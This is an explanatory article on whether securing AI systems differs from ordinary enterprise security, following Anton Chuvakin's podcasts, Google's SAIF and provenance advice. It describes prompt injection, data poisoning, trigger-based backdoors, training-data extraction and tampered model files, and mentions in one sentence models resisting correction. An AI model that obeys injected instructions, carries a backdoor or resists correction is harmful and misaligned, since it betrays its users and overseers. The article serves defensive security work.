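# Anton Chuvakin on whether securing AI differs from securing other systems

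## 2022 to mid-2023: how Chuvakin came to ask the question

Anton Chuvakin is a security adviser at Google Cloud, the part of Google that rents computing power and software to other organisations. Since at least 2022 he has asked how far securing an AI system differs from securing any other large, complex business system. A bank or hospital group that wants to use AI already has a security department with staff, tools and written procedures, and it must decide whether that department can treat AI as one more system or must learn a new kind of work. In a 2023 paper, Chuvakin and two colleagues answered that most of the existing work carries over, some of it changes a lot, and a few of the threats are new.

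His own background is in detecting break-ins and responding to them, which was his main subject during eight years as an analyst at Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology. He left in June 2019, according to SANS's *Dr. Anton Chuvakin*. The security trade credits him with the term EDR. Chuvakin (2013) proposed "Endpoint Threat Detection & Response" as the name for tools that detect and investigate suspicious activity on individual computers, and by 2015 the name had shrunk to EDR. Much of the 2013 post discusses which products belong under the label, which fit only in part, and which (the tools that block attacks outright) somebody else should name. His question about AI is also about where to draw the line between categories.

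At Google he co-hosts the company's Cloud Security Podcast and works in the Office of the CISO (chief information security officer), the executive responsible for an organisation's security. In Witts's interview *Google Cloud’s Anton Chuvakin* (2026), he describes the office as a group that helps customers, advises colleagues and does a little research, outside any sales channel. Google Cloud does sell AI services, though, and has an interest in customers believing they can secure them.

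### What hangs on the answer

A CISO relies on controls, which are measures that make attacks harder to carry out or easier to spot. Existing controls are the ones companies had before generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Access control determines who may open a file or run a program. Encryption makes stolen data unreadable without a key. Logging records who did what, and network limits stop machines from connecting to others they don't need to reach. In code review, a second person checks software before it runs.

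If an AI system is one more enterprise system, the CISO extends each of these to it. The training data goes under the same access rules as the payroll data, and requests to the model go into the same logs. If it is something else, the company needs a second programme with its own specialists, tools and budget, and somebody to manage the boundary between the two. A guest on Chuvakin's Cloud Security Podcast was later asked the organisational version of this question, in *EP173 SAIF in Focus*: whether AI security would be a separate domain in two or three years, or a part of application, data or cloud security.

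A company that sees no difference between securing AI and securing other systems may guard its servers well but train a model on data that an attacker has altered, while one that sees only differences may buy exotic defences and leave a storage folder open to the internet. The reading for Cloud Security Podcast's *EP150 Taming the AI Beast* includes a real example of such an exposure, a report that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally leaked 38 terabytes of company data. Access control exists to prevent this kind of accident.

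### The podcast interviews

Chuvakin has said he has been "a little obsessed" with the question since before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and the published notes of the podcast he co-hosts support this. In February 2022, he and his co-host interviewed the CISO of DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. The notes to Cloud Security Podcast's *EP52 Securing AI with DeepMind CISO* (2022) begin with the remark that people spend a lot of time on AI safety, then turn to security. They include questions about how securing AI differs from securing "another data-intensive, complex, enterprise application" and which attacks on AI would appear first in real life.

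The notes list questions but no answers, though one listener wrote down some of the conversation. Forbes' *Supply Chain Attacks On AI* (2022), published that April, discusses a Google security podcast on AI. This was almost certainly the DeepMind episode, since the programme had covered the subject only once by then. The speakers had mentioned data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants, and had treated it as a supply-chain attack. That label matters for Chuvakin's question because companies already knew supply-chain attacks from ordinary software, where a flaw in one widely shared component, such as the Log4j library, exposes everyone who built on it. Poisoning works the same way, but through data instead of code.

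In June 2022 the podcast featured Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Google who studies attacks on machine learning. According to Adversa AI's *Towards Trusted AI Week 24* (2022), Carlini named three attacks that worry researchers: poisoning, evasion and extraction. Evasion relies on adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker crafts to make a model give a wrong output. Extraction means getting a model to reveal information it should not, such as its training data. Carlini also pointed out that developers cannot trust large training sets because they take them from the internet.

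Some of these three attacks are more familiar to a security department than others. Extraction ends in data theft, which every CISO knows, although the thief gets the data by querying the model, without having to break into the database. Poisoning resembles software tampering. Evasion is the hardest to match to a familiar threat, because the attacker doesn't break or steal anything and the model runs exactly as its developers built it.

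The bluntest case that securing AI is different came in September 2022 from Alex Polyakov, the head of Adversa AI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. His company had gone through some 2,000 research papers on attacks against AI. The notes from Cloud Security Podcast (2022) show that Chuvakin and his co-host, Timothy Peacock, asked him about the main differences between protecting AI and protecting traditional enterprise applications. According to his company's own summary, in Adversa AI's *Towards Trusted AI Week 39* (2022), he explained why traditional protection methods "did not apply to AI systems". The summary omits his reasoning, and it comes from a company that sells an alternative to those methods. Taken literally, the claim is also too strong, since traditional server security can help prevent someone from copying a model.

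There was less evidence of real attacks than Polyakov's 2,000 papers might suggest. When the company behind the Forbes article tried in 2020 to collect the most critical AI security incidents of the previous decade, it found six to mention. A year later it had more than enough for a list of ten, including one in which a man fooled a facial recognition system while trying to steal over $2.5 million in state funds. So in 2022 the argument that AI needed its own kind of security rested mostly on researchers' experiments. Probably the most useful question Chuvakin and Peacock asked Polyakov in the interview was which threats were already real and which were a few years off. When he returned for Cloud Security Podcast's *EP217 Red Teaming AI*, they were still asking whether the mistakes in AI systems were truly new or "old mistakes in new clothing".

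### Google's Secure AI Framework

By mid-2023, companies were rushing generative AI into their products. On 8 June, Google security executives Royal Hansen and Phil Venables published the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), as SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models from hacking* (2023) reported. SAIF is a guide, not a product or a binding standard. In the launch post, Google lists four risks specific to AI: theft of the model, poisoning of its training data, extraction of confidential information from that data, and prompt injection, which is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction.

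Nearly all of the framework's six elements mix old practice with something new. The table separates the two, drawing on the launch post and the longer guide Google issued with it, *Secure AI Framework Approach*.

| Element | What it extends | What it adds because of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expand security foundations to AI | Access control, encryption, secure infrastructure, checks on input | Tracking of training data; protection of the model itself against theft and tampering |
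| Extend detection and response | Monitoring, threat intelligence, incident plans | A watch on what enters and leaves a model; plans for harmful content and AI privacy violations |
| Automate defences | Automated response to incidents | AI tools for the defenders, with people making the important decisions |
| Harmonise controls across platforms | One set of controls for all tools | Very little: the same controls on AI platforms, and regular reviews of AI use |
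| Adapt controls and speed up feedback | Penetration tests and "red team" exercises, in which friendly hackers attack the system | Further training of a model in response to attacks |
| Put AI risk in its business context | Risk assessment, rules for outside suppliers | An inventory of models; checks on whether their behaviour drifts |

The middle column is the fuller one. Harmonising controls is good practice familiar to any large company, and the third element is mostly about using AI for security rather than securing AI. The fifth element breaks most clearly with the past. Engineers repair a conventional program by changing its code, whereas Google proposes to fine-tune a model, or train it further, so that it responds better to attacks. Few security departments in 2023 had anyone who could do that.

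Google took the similarity furthest in an example under the first element, which compared prompt injection with SQL injection. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web form and a poorly written program runs them. Developers have long defended against this by cleaning and limiting what users can submit, and Google suggested that organisations adapt the same measures against prompt injection. This applied an old remedy to an attack listed among the risks specific to AI. Google said the adapted measures would "help better defend" against the attack, not that they would prevent it.

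The guide turns Chuvakin's question into a procedure. A team lists the company's existing controls, maps them to its planned use of AI, judges whether each is suitable, plans for the gaps, and then measures whether the controls lower the risk. The results depend on the use. A model that takes input from the public needs different security from one that trades stocks, and a company that trains its own model has more to protect than one that rents a finished one. Google also advises companies to teach their current security staff about AI rather than hire AI specialists, arguing that an outsider needs longer to learn the organisation than an insider needs to learn the technology. It also warns that overlapping control frameworks add cost and complexity. This advice makes sense if most existing security work carries over to AI, but it would be poor advice if Polyakov were right.

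Venables, then Google Cloud's CISO, put the case for similarity most plainly when he presented the framework to the press. In Axios' *Google lays out its vision for securing AI*, he said that his team had realised "fairly quickly" that managing security around AI was "quite resonant with how you think about managing data access". He added that mature organisations already followed many of SAIF's practices elsewhere, and that people looking for advanced methods should remember to get the basics right. Techzine's *Google’s Secure AI Framework democratizes responsible AI use* likewise described much of the framework as familiar and applicable to conventional software.

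### Venables's answer

Chuvakin put the question to Venables on the podcast that summer, in episode 135. Venables had come to Google from the same job at Goldman Sachs and had built the office where Chuvakin worked. Eighteen months earlier, Chuvakin had asked what was different about securing AI, but according to the notes from Cloud Security Podcast (2023), dated 21 August, he now asked whether it was more similar or more different, which allows the answer that not much has changed.

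Venables gave a three-part answer without picking a side, and Chuvakin quotes it at length in his own blog post, which appears on Security Boulevard as *New Paper*. First, Venables said, securing AI is like securing software, because a company has to manage where the components came from, build them securely, and test them again whenever something changes. Second, it is like data security and data governance, because the training data, the test data and the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) all need protection and a tamper-evident record of where they came from and how they were changed (provenance). The company also has to consider who owns the intellectual property in that data. Third, the company has to control what goes into the running system and what comes out, with guardrails and "circuit breakers" around the model to keep it from revealing sensitive information or producing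 unexpected output.

A CISO could hand the first part to the people who secure software and the second to the people who govern data, though the two groups would have to work together more closely than usual. The third has less precedent, because companies have always checked input but have had less reason to distrust the output of their own systems. A generative model can answer an innocent request with something false or offensive, which access rules and encryption won't catch. Dark Reading's *Securing AI*, an article from Google Cloud in the outlet's section for partners, builds on Venables's remark and claims that a traditional system never gives a malicious output without a malicious input. That claim goes too far, since a software bug can also produce harmful output from harmless input.

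Venables's answer is limited as evidence because he and Chuvakin worked in the same office and were presenting one position. The podcast notes already list the 2023 paper among their resources, so Venables was not an independent source who led Chuvakin to his conclusion.

### Where Chuvakin drew the line

In the same blog post, Chuvakin concedes that AI security raises broader issues than securing a customer database does, joking that no film has a customer-records server taking over the world. But he complains that many otherwise intelligent conversations about AI security "devolve into discussions about the fate of humanity", and he wanted to separate those longer-term concerns from what affects large organisations adopting AI now. *Securing AI*, his paper with Stone and Popova-Jones, also leaves the ethical implications of AI for humanity out of scope and refers readers to Google's Responsible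 AI principles.

He also had a practical reason to ask only about security, since that was at least a question a CISO could answer. He later told Witts that most of his talks in 2023 and 2024 began with a slide listing everything CISOs were now expected to handle because of AI, including security, privacy, compliance, ethical use and intellectual property. He thought this was unfair because CISOs are neither trained nor employed as ethicists.

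His other reason was that "most sane people today" worried more about data theft than about a robot rebellion. He says this became clear when he asked his podcast guests. This is an impression rather than a survey result, and guests on a security podcast probably worry about data theft more than most people do because it is part of their work.

Chuvakin treats security as protecting something valuable from people who might steal, alter or misuse it. This excludes harm that needs no attacker, such as a capable model pursuing aims its developers never intended or resisting their attempts to correct it. It also excludes effects on society that no single company could manage. Some researchers consider these the most serious problems that AI poses, while others find them remote or badly defined. Chuvakin's guidance for CISOs covers how to keep other people from tampering with a model, but not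 whether to trust a model that nobody has tampered with.

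## The 2023 paper: what stays the same and what changes

Chuvakin wrote *Securing AI: Similar or Different?* with his colleagues John Stone and Tanya Popova-Jones. This short guide for CISOs and their teams covers eight security domains and lists what stays the same and what changes with AI in each. A domain is a branch of security work, such as network security, and often has its own staff and tools in a large company.

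### Scope and division of work

Chuvakin and colleagues cover the security of AI systems that organisations develop, deploy or use. They leave out ethics, consumer AI services on the web, security products that contain AI, and attackers' use of AI. They don't quite keep to the last exclusion, since they later warn that someone could use an AI system to automate attacks or generate fake login credentials. Their advice, like SAIF's, depends on how a company uses AI, and they want a fresh risk assessment for each new use.

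The 2023 paper describes six steps in building an AI system: defining the problem, collecting and preparing data, designing the model, training and testing it, building it into a product, and monitoring and adjusting it. Every step involves some security work. Before collecting data, the team should check which regulations apply. Data collection requires access control, encryption and records of where the data came from. The finished product needs filters on user inputs and model outputs, as well as monitoring for signs of misuse. A security team that waits for code to review joins around the third step, after other people have chosen the data that will shape the model's behaviour.

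Security work is also split between a model's vendor and its customer, much as in cloud computing, where a customer can use a securely built platform insecurely. The vendor builds and runs the controls, and should be able to describe how it developed the model and protected the training data. The customer picks a vendor with a good record, reviews its controls, configures them and checks that they work. Many companies fall between these two roles. According to OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from an open community of software security specialists, a company that fine-tunes a rented model shares responsibility with its supplier, and should record who is responsible for each component instead of applying one label to the whole product.

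### The eight domains

The table gives the main similarity and difference for each domain. Denial of service means flooding a system with requests until it stops working.

| Domain | Main similarity | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Risk assessment, inventories, approval by people with defined roles | Opaque models make decisions that affect people, so ethics and privacy teams join the process |
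| Threats | Unauthorised access, malware, data theft, supply-chain attacks | Adversarial examples and data poisoning |
| Application security | Ordinary flaws such as input injection and misconfiguration | Less predictable behaviour; a need for adversarial testing |
| Data security and privacy | Access control, encryption, backups | Models can memorise training data; inputs and outputs both need filters |
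| Network and endpoint security | The same network attacks and the same controls | More complexity and more connections to other systems |
| Detection and response | Monitoring, with human analysts and responders | Harmful content in inputs and outputs; drift in models that keep learning |
| Assessment | Vulnerability scanners and penetration tests | Statistical tests of accuracy, reliability and bias |
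| Availability | Denial-of-service attacks | Heavy use of processing power and memory, which makes overload easier |

In his launch post on Security Boulevard, Chuvakin promised to note which domains apply "without major changes" and which "change a lot". The paper does not rank them, but the lengths of its lists of differences are a rough guide. It lists one difference for network and endpoint security (an endpoint is a device such as a laptop) and nine for data security and privacy. Governance, application security and detection have at least five each. Assessment has only three, but one is that code reviews and scans may no longer be enough.

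A long list means that the three had a lot to write about a domain, not necessarily that the domain is dangerous. Their one judgement of importance is that the governance of data and models is "extra critical" for AI. They reason that the accuracy and ownership of stored data matter far more once a company trains a system on that data to make decisions or write code.

### Where the differences come from

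Engineers write the rules in ordinary software, but a machine learning model gets its rules from examples, which is why Chuvakin and colleagues describe AI systems as relying on data "for programming". Those rules may not be the ones its developers intended. In *AI is just software*, Rob van der Veer (2024) gives the example of a model trained to tell huskies from wolves. It seemed to work perfectly until the engineers checked which parts of each picture it used and found that it was detecting snow, because every wolf in the training pictures had snow behind it.

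Adversarial examples exploit this gap between what people see and what a model responds to. According to McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020), in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, an attacker can often make a model fail by making very small changes to an input it classifies correctly. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, on the blog of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, Lai and Spring mention inputs that make cars misbehave on road courses or hide objects from security camera software. Developers have no faulty line of code to fix, so testers have to search for such inputs. Chuvakin and colleagues warn that application security engineers may not know how to do this.

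Models are also opaque and often non-deterministic, meaning the same request can produce different answers. A reviewer can, at least in principle, read a program and work out what it will do, but a model consists of numbers that can't be read this way. A company therefore has to judge a model by its behaviour on many samples, and a good result holds only for the version tested. OWASP AI Exchange advises retesting after any change to a model, its instructions or the data it draws on.

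This opacity also makes incidents harder to investigate. Tim Schulz, who founded the AI red team at the telecoms company Verizon, told McGraw in a 2026 podcast that security teams there had expected the kind of logs they use to reconstruct an incident, but the machine learning engineers could give them only records of requests to the model.

Memorisation is a problem especially for data security, because some training data remains in the finished model. The textbook cause is overfitting, where a model stores its examples instead of learning a general pattern, but large models can also memorise individual passages while working well overall. Extraction attacks recover this data. Farrow, who interviewed Gary McGraw in 2024, had watched Nicholas Carlini show a security conference how to extract almost exact copies of paintings from image models. A subtler attack feeds in one person's details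 and studies the output for signs that they were in the training data.

Encrypting the original database doesn't stop any of this, and deleting a record from the database doesn't delete it from the model. McGraw and colleagues say that removing it from the model may require retraining from scratch, which is expensive and often infeasible. Lai and Spring offer a rule that any security department could understand, which is to restrict access to a model as tightly as access to its training data.

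Even a model that leaks nothing needs the guardrails Venables described. Chuvakin and colleagues mention harmful outputs to catch, such as toxic language, malicious code in software a model writes for developers, and output that threatens other systems. Van der Veer adds that attackers have talked chatbots into legally binding deals.

### An illustration: the support chatbot

Suppose a company rents a language model and fine-tunes it on its support tickets to answer customers on its website.

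Governance starts with the usual approval process and an entry in the system inventory. The new tasks are deciding what the chatbot may promise and making sure customers know they are talking to an AI. In threat modelling, the security team still lists who might attack a system and how, but the list now includes people who try to extract old tickets from the model. In application security, engineers review the chat page's code like any other code, but they also have to learn adversarial testing and try many misleading requests.

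Data security takes the most new work. Access control and encryption still protect the ticket archive, but tickets contain names, addresses and sometimes passwords, and the model may memorise any of them. By Lai and Spring's rule, giving the public access to the chatbot amounts to giving them access to the tickets. So the company has to remove personal details before training and decide how it will handle customers' later requests to delete their data.

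For network security, the company keeps its existing firewalls and access checks and adds a list of the other systems the chatbot can reach. For detection, it sends the chatbot's logs to its existing monitoring system, but it now also has to define a bad answer, because a malware detection tool doesn't distinguish a leaked address from any other text. For assessment, it keeps the regular penetration test and adds a set of sample questions, which it runs again whenever it retrains the model. For availability, it keeps the usual limit on requests per visitor and adds a limit on the length of each request, because a few very long requests can use as much computing power as a flood of short ones.

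The company's existing staff could do most of this, but they would need people who understand the model to help test it, clean the tickets and judge the answers. If the company rented the model without fine-tuning it, most of the work on training data would disappear. This fits the OWASP AI Exchange's advice that most AI security controls are familiar ones unless a company trains its own model.

### The ten recommendations

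Chuvakin and colleagues end the paper with ten recommendations. Seven apply ordinary security practice to AI: governance throughout the system's life, an inventory of AI systems, data security, secure software development, education, an acceptable use policy, and an incident response plan.

Secure deployment, threat detection and testing also have familiar names, but they include new work. Deployment includes filtering prompts and outputs. Detection includes checking a model's output, which may contain signs that someone has compromised the model. Testing involves an AI red team with both security and AI experts. A stricter count would move secure software development into this group, leaving six areas in the other, because the three authors want its practices to cover data as well as code.

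### Gaps in the paper

A CISO with a limited budget would struggle to set priorities from these lists. Apart from the remark about governance, Chuvakin and colleagues don't say which differences matter most, and they cite no incidents to help a reader decide. The limited evidence available at the time suggested that the old attacks were the greater concern. In Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024), Daryan Dehghanpisheh, president of the AI security company Protect AI, said that anyone who wants to trick a model or steal from it has much easier options, such as impersonating someone to deceive a company's AI engineers. He had a commercial reason to say the opposite, so his view deserves some weight.

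The list of threats also includes bias and hallucination (false output that a model presents as fact), which, unlike data poisoning, don't need an attacker. This is awkward because Chuvakin complained that CISOs were having to answer for everything about AI, and the paper suggests leaving bias to the team that develops the model. Hallucination belongs on the list more than bias does, because attackers can exploit it. Van der Veer describes how ChatGPT invented the name of a software package, which an attacker could register and fill with malicious code. The researcher Bar Lanyado tried this with a harmless package, and many people downloaded it.

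The paper's strangest omission is prompt injection, a term it never uses, although Google had listed the attack in SAIF's launch post that June. The closest term is "input injection", which Chuvakin and colleagues list among the flaws that AI shares with traditional software. If they meant this to include prompt injection, they were following SAIF's comparison of the attack with SQL injection, but few readers would have guessed that. By June 2024, prompt injection was first on OWASP's list of risks for language models, as van der Veer told his audience.

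### AI as ordinary software

Lai and Spring put much less emphasis on the differences. In their post, which MeriTalk dates to 18 August 2023, they call AI "a type of software system" and ask AI makers to begin with the practices already expected of software. They are more concrete than Chuvakin and colleagues. They say that programs that open model files should guard against hidden code, that flaws in AI systems should get public identification numbers as other software flaws do, and that models and their data should appear in a product's list of components.

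They accept that adversarial examples would remain after all this, and that these differ in practice from ordinary bad input. But they think such problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who wants to change a model's output can also do it by breaking into the underlying system. Applied to the paper's table, this would mean working through the column of similarities before the column of differences. That is good advice for a model deep inside a company's network, but weaker for the support chatbot, because any visitor can type a question and very few could break into a server.

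Van der Veer, who founded the OWASP AI Exchange and works for the consultancy Software Improvement Group, meant "AI is just software" partly as reassurance, since companies already know about teams, testing and documentation, and partly as a warning, since people have a poor record of producing good software. When his company compared AI systems with the thousands of systems in its benchmark, most scored well below average on maintainability. Only 2% of their code was for automated testing, compared with 43% in the benchmark. A gap this wide suggests that some of the extra risk comes from how AI teams work, although maintainability isn't the same as security and his company sells help with maintainability.

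Van der Veer's argument would apply to only some of the differences in the table. Chuvakin and colleagues list as one difference the possibility that people without training in security or standard development practice will build AI systems. That difference would shrink if AI engineers joined ordinary software teams, as van der Veer recommends, but memorisation and adversarial examples would remain. He acknowledges such limits, saying that no available measure fully fixes poisoned training data and that prompt injection is impossible to solve, and he tells companies not to use AI at all where the remaining risk is too high. His slogan is mostly about how to run AI projects and is consistent with some attacks being new.

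### McGraw's view: the risks are in the design

Gary McGraw, who co-wrote some of the early books on software security and co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), thinks the trouble starts earlier, when engineers design a machine learning system. Chuvakin and colleagues link to BIML's taxonomy of attacks. McGraw was a guest on the Cloud Security Podcast in November 2023, and according to the show notes, he was asked whether securing AI is similar to or different from securing other systems.

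McGraw and colleagues had published their own analysis almost four years earlier. It divided a generic machine learning system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and identified 78 risks. Some involve an attacker, while others are mistakes by well-meaning engineers. Their top ten starts with adversarial examples and data poisoning, and also includes irreproducible results and errors introduced when engineers convert data for the model. In January 2024 BIML published a similar analysis of large language models, which identified 81 risks. Dark Reading reports that 23 of these are in the "black box", the vendor's decisions about data and training that customers cannot see. BIML's lists, like the paper's, rest on expert judgement rather than counts of incidents.

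McGraw compares this with the 1990s, when companies patched one software bug after another before they learned to design programs securely. BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) likens AI security today to software security in 1998. McGraw doubts that red teaming can prove a system safe, telling Farrow that "you cannot pen test your way to security", because a system that survives the known attacks may still fail against an unknown one. He accused NIST, the US standards institute, of believing otherwise. This seems unfair, since NIST's Apostol Vassilev told Dark Reading that practically all available defences were "limited and incomplete".

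McGraw's approach would change the table more than CISA's or van der Veer's. The table's rows would be the parts of a machine learning system, because one flaw in the training data can cause problems in governance, data security, testing and detection at once. A design review would come before any red teaming. Bias and hallucination could stay, since McGraw and colleagues hold that an unreliable or fragile system cannot be secure. The division of duties would also change. Chuvakin and colleagues tell customers to review a vendor's controls, but McGraw argues in TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models* that customers have little ability to manage flaws inside a black box. He wants regulators to make vendors disclose what went into their models.

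How far McGraw disagrees with Chuvakin depends on what counts as existing security. In March, McGraw (2026) spoke in *Silver Bullet Security Podcast 154* of flaws that "traditional software security can't touch". The following month, Goldman (2026), in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*, quoted him as saying that the field could apply its lessons from software to machine learning. Both statements can be true if the old tools don't work on machine learning but careful design review does. Such review is most useful to the few companies that build large models. A CISO who rents a model can review the design of the application around it, but has to rely on the supplier for the model itself.

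## 2024 to early 2026: supply chains, SAIF controls and advice to CISOs

A company that rents or downloads a model needs a way to check what its supplier did, even without the disclosure rules McGraw wants. For this, Google borrowed from software supply-chain security, which aims to ensure that the parts of a program are the ones their makers released. Chuvakin discussed this approach in October 2025, in his most detailed comparison between AI and ordinary software.

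### Poisoned data and tampered models

Google's *Risks*, a catalogue that accompanies SAIF, compares data poisoning to maliciously changing an application's logic. An attacker adds, alters or deletes training examples to make the model less accurate or push it towards a particular answer. The attacker can also plant a backdoor that leaves the model working normally until its input contains a certain trigger. An attacker can do this without a break-in by altering a public web source and waiting for developers to collect it, and Google cites research in which this cost very little.

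Tampering changes the model or the code around it. An insider might overwrite some of the weights, or an outsider might upload an altered copy of a popular model under a convincing name. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a paper for Google, mentions a demonstration of the second method that used a model altered to spread misinformation.

The real attacks they describe were cruder. In 2023 and early 2024, certain free models came with malware that could steal data from people who downloaded them or let an attacker run code on their machines. Some common model file formats can run code when a program opens the file, so an attacker doesn't need to change anything the model has learned. This is ordinary malware delivered in a model file, which is why Lai and Spring wanted programs to guard against code hidden in such files.

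### What carries over and what doesn't

Chuvakin (2025) begins *Same same but also different* by saying that AI development resembles traditional software development, so existing security measures should adapt readily. In a more detailed comparison, Chaudhuri and colleagues liken training to the build, the step that turns source code into a finished program. The datasets, training software and code for the model's architecture are the ingredients, and the model is the finished package.

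Chuvakin then lists three differences. The first is that AI depends more on data than on code. Programmers keep code in version control, which records every change and lets them undo it, but the equivalent tools for datasets are less mature. People clean, copy and extend a dataset, often without giving it a new version number, so two models whose records list the same dataset may have learned from different data.

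He also says that models are opaque, as the 2023 paper had noted, whereas engineers can inspect code. Training can be hard to retrace because it is often a series of improvised steps that nobody records in one place.

The last difference he lists is that provenance matters more for AI. This follows from the other two, since a product's history matters more when nobody can inspect the product. The concept of provenance also comes from traditional software security. Cost might have been a better third item. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that a developer who finds a bug can usually rebuild a program cheaply, while retraining a large model is slow and expensive. A company therefore gains a lot from knowing exactly which models it has to retrain.

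### How provenance works

A list of ingredients shows what is in a piece of software. Provenance also records how it was built, in a form that reveals later changes. The build system records the sources, the tools, the result and a hash of the finished file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. It then signs the record with a cryptographic key. Before using the software, the customer's system recomputes the hash, checks the signature and rejects anything that doesn't match.

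Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a public scheme for doing this in stages. It grew out of an internal Google system meant to stop any single employee from changing live software without approval. Google published SLSA in 2021 and soon gave it to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Each level demands more than the one below, so a company can start with a simple record and improve it. At the higher levels, the record must come from an isolated system that the person who started the build doesn't control, because that person could otherwise falsify it.

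Those higher levels are hard to reach with AI because training runs for a long time on specialised hardware, often across several systems, and is difficult to isolate. In April 2024 Google was still adopting SLSA for its own models and exploring whether it could fill in the records from its logs of who had accessed which data.

Developers also have to be willing to use the scheme. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, let developers sign their uploads, but few did, probably because looking after the keys was tedious. Chuvakin takes this as a warning that security measures fail when developers won't or can't use them. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend Sigstore, a free signing service whose keys can expire soon after use, so developers don't have to look after them.

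### A record for one model

Chuvakin advises companies to begin with a few basic questions about each model. Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes a general image recognition model to find abnormalities in chest X-rays. Its record might look like this.

| Question | Entry | What staff can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Who trained it? | The radiology team's training account, with the date | Trace an unapproved training run |
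| On what data? | X-ray collection, version 4, with its fingerprint and a link to the original scans | Find every model that learned from a faulty batch |
| With what code? | Training script, version 12, and the release of the training software | Find the models affected by a bug |
| From which base model? | General image model, release 2, with its publisher's signature | Find the models that may have inherited a backdoor |
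| Has anyone changed it since? | A signed fingerprint of the finished weights | Reject an altered copy |

If the publisher of the base model announces six months later that release 2 contains a backdoor, the hospital can search its records and withdraw the affected models the same day. Without records, it would have to ask every team what they had used and rely on their memory.

The record helps much less if the data was bad from the start. Suppose a contractor mislabelled 200 scans before the hospital bought the collection. If the hospital then fingerprints the scans and signs the fingerprint, every later check succeeds, because a signature shows only that nobody has changed the data since. Chaudhuri and colleagues admit that data provenance "does not convey the supply chain integrity of data", and in 2024 they were still investigating signatures for datasets. They also say that Google's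 internal system, SLSA and a data catalogue together address all the risks in their paper. That claim is too generous, since those risks include poisoning before or during data collection. They do recommend cleaning outside data early, but that is separate from recording where it came from.

The level of detail matters too. If the record gives only the name of the X-ray collection, the hospital can't tell a patient whether the model learned from her scan. Listing every scan would solve this but takes more space and effort, and Chaudhuri and colleagues leave the choice open. A record therefore mostly helps limit the damage from poisoning after somebody has discovered it.

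### SAIF's risks and controls

To catch poisoned data before training, someone has to examine the data itself, and this check is one of many controls that Google has added to SAIF since 2023. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* covers 15 risks and shows where each one enters an AI system, where it becomes visible and where a company can reduce it. The map divides the system into four components, which are data, infrastructure, model and application. Google's catalogue also states who can act on each risk.

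| Who can reduce the risk | Risks |
|---|---|
| Companies that train models | Data poisoning; unauthorised training data; tampering with a model's source; excessive handling of user data |
| Companies that build products on models | Denial of service; copying a model by studying its answers; insecure plugins and other connected software; insecure output; rogue actions |
| Both | Theft of the model; tampering during deployment; prompt injection; evasion; disclosure of sensitive data; correct guesses about sensitive data |

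A company that only uses other people's models can work on 11 of the 15 SAIF risks. It must rely on its supplier to deal with data poisoning and source tampering, so it has good reason to ask for the supplier's provenance records.

The controls come in six groups. Four match the components, and the other two are assurance (including testing and incident response) and governance (including policies and staff education). Curry and Beanish go through them one by one in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, a technical paper from December 2025. Chuvakin co-wrote the posts presenting the paper, but not the paper itself. In the first post, which has the same title, Curry and Chuvakin (2025) describe the task as "adapting proven security principles to a new lifecycle".

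Some of the controls need hardly any adapting. "Model and Data Access Controls" means letting as few employees as possible reach the models, weights and datasets. Curry and Beanish recommend giving each account only the permissions it needs, encrypting the data, and drawing a boundary around sensitive projects so that nobody can copy files out, all of which a bank could also do to protect its payroll.

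"Training Data Sanitization", which has no close equivalent in payroll, means finding and removing poisoned or sensitive material before a model learns from it. Software can detect and mask names, account numbers and health details. For poisoning, Curry and Beanish suggest automated checks that raise an alert when the statistics of a dataset change, for instance when many values go missing. These checks should catch a clumsy attacker but may miss a careful one who adds a few plausible examples without changing the statistics much. They might also miss the hospital's 200 mislabelled scans if the labels were wrong from the beginning.

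Curry and Chuvakin (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, reduced the paper to three rules. The first is that data is the new perimeter, the boundary that a security team defends, which was traditionally the edge of the company's network. They want companies to shift their attention from protecting the model to cleaning what goes into it. They also recommend differential privacy, which adds calculated noise to data or training so that nobody can pick out an individual. The other two rules, on prompts and AI agents, concern newer threats.

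This slogan overstates the change. In January they wrote that a model "is only as secure as the data that feeds it", but a month earlier they had said the same of the infrastructure it runs on. Both are true, and clean training data won't stop a thief from copying the weights. The rule is most useful to companies that train or fine-tune models. A company that rents a finished model can control only the data its employees and customers put in.

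Google also earns money from much of this advice. For each control, Curry and Beanish describe what Google already does and then list what the customer should consider, mostly Google Cloud products. All five suggestions for access control are Google services or features. Chuvakin's office may well be outside the sales channel, as he told Witts, but a reader who follows the paper still ends up buying from Google. The controls don't depend on Google's products, though, and a company can follow the supply-chain advice with free tools.

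### Ranking uses and writing rules

Chuvakin's advice to CISOs starts with what the company wants to do with AI. *7 key questions CISOs need to answer to drive secure, effective AI*, which he wrote with Kaganovich, suggests ranking each use by whether outsiders can reach it, whether it involves sensitive data, whether its decisions significantly affect individuals, and whether the business depends on it.

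The same threat can pose a much greater risk in one use of AI than in another. In *SAIF in the real world*, Chuvakin and Stone compare the risk of prompt injection in three invented assistants. One helps new employees find internal documents, another answers anyone on the internet, and the most dangerous can cancel customers' orders and buy replacements. They warn security teams against fixating on new threats without considering how the AI is used. In a guest post for the trade site Cybersecurity Dive, Chuvakin similarly notes that a company preoccupied with prompt injection can still fall victim to a classic SQL injection.

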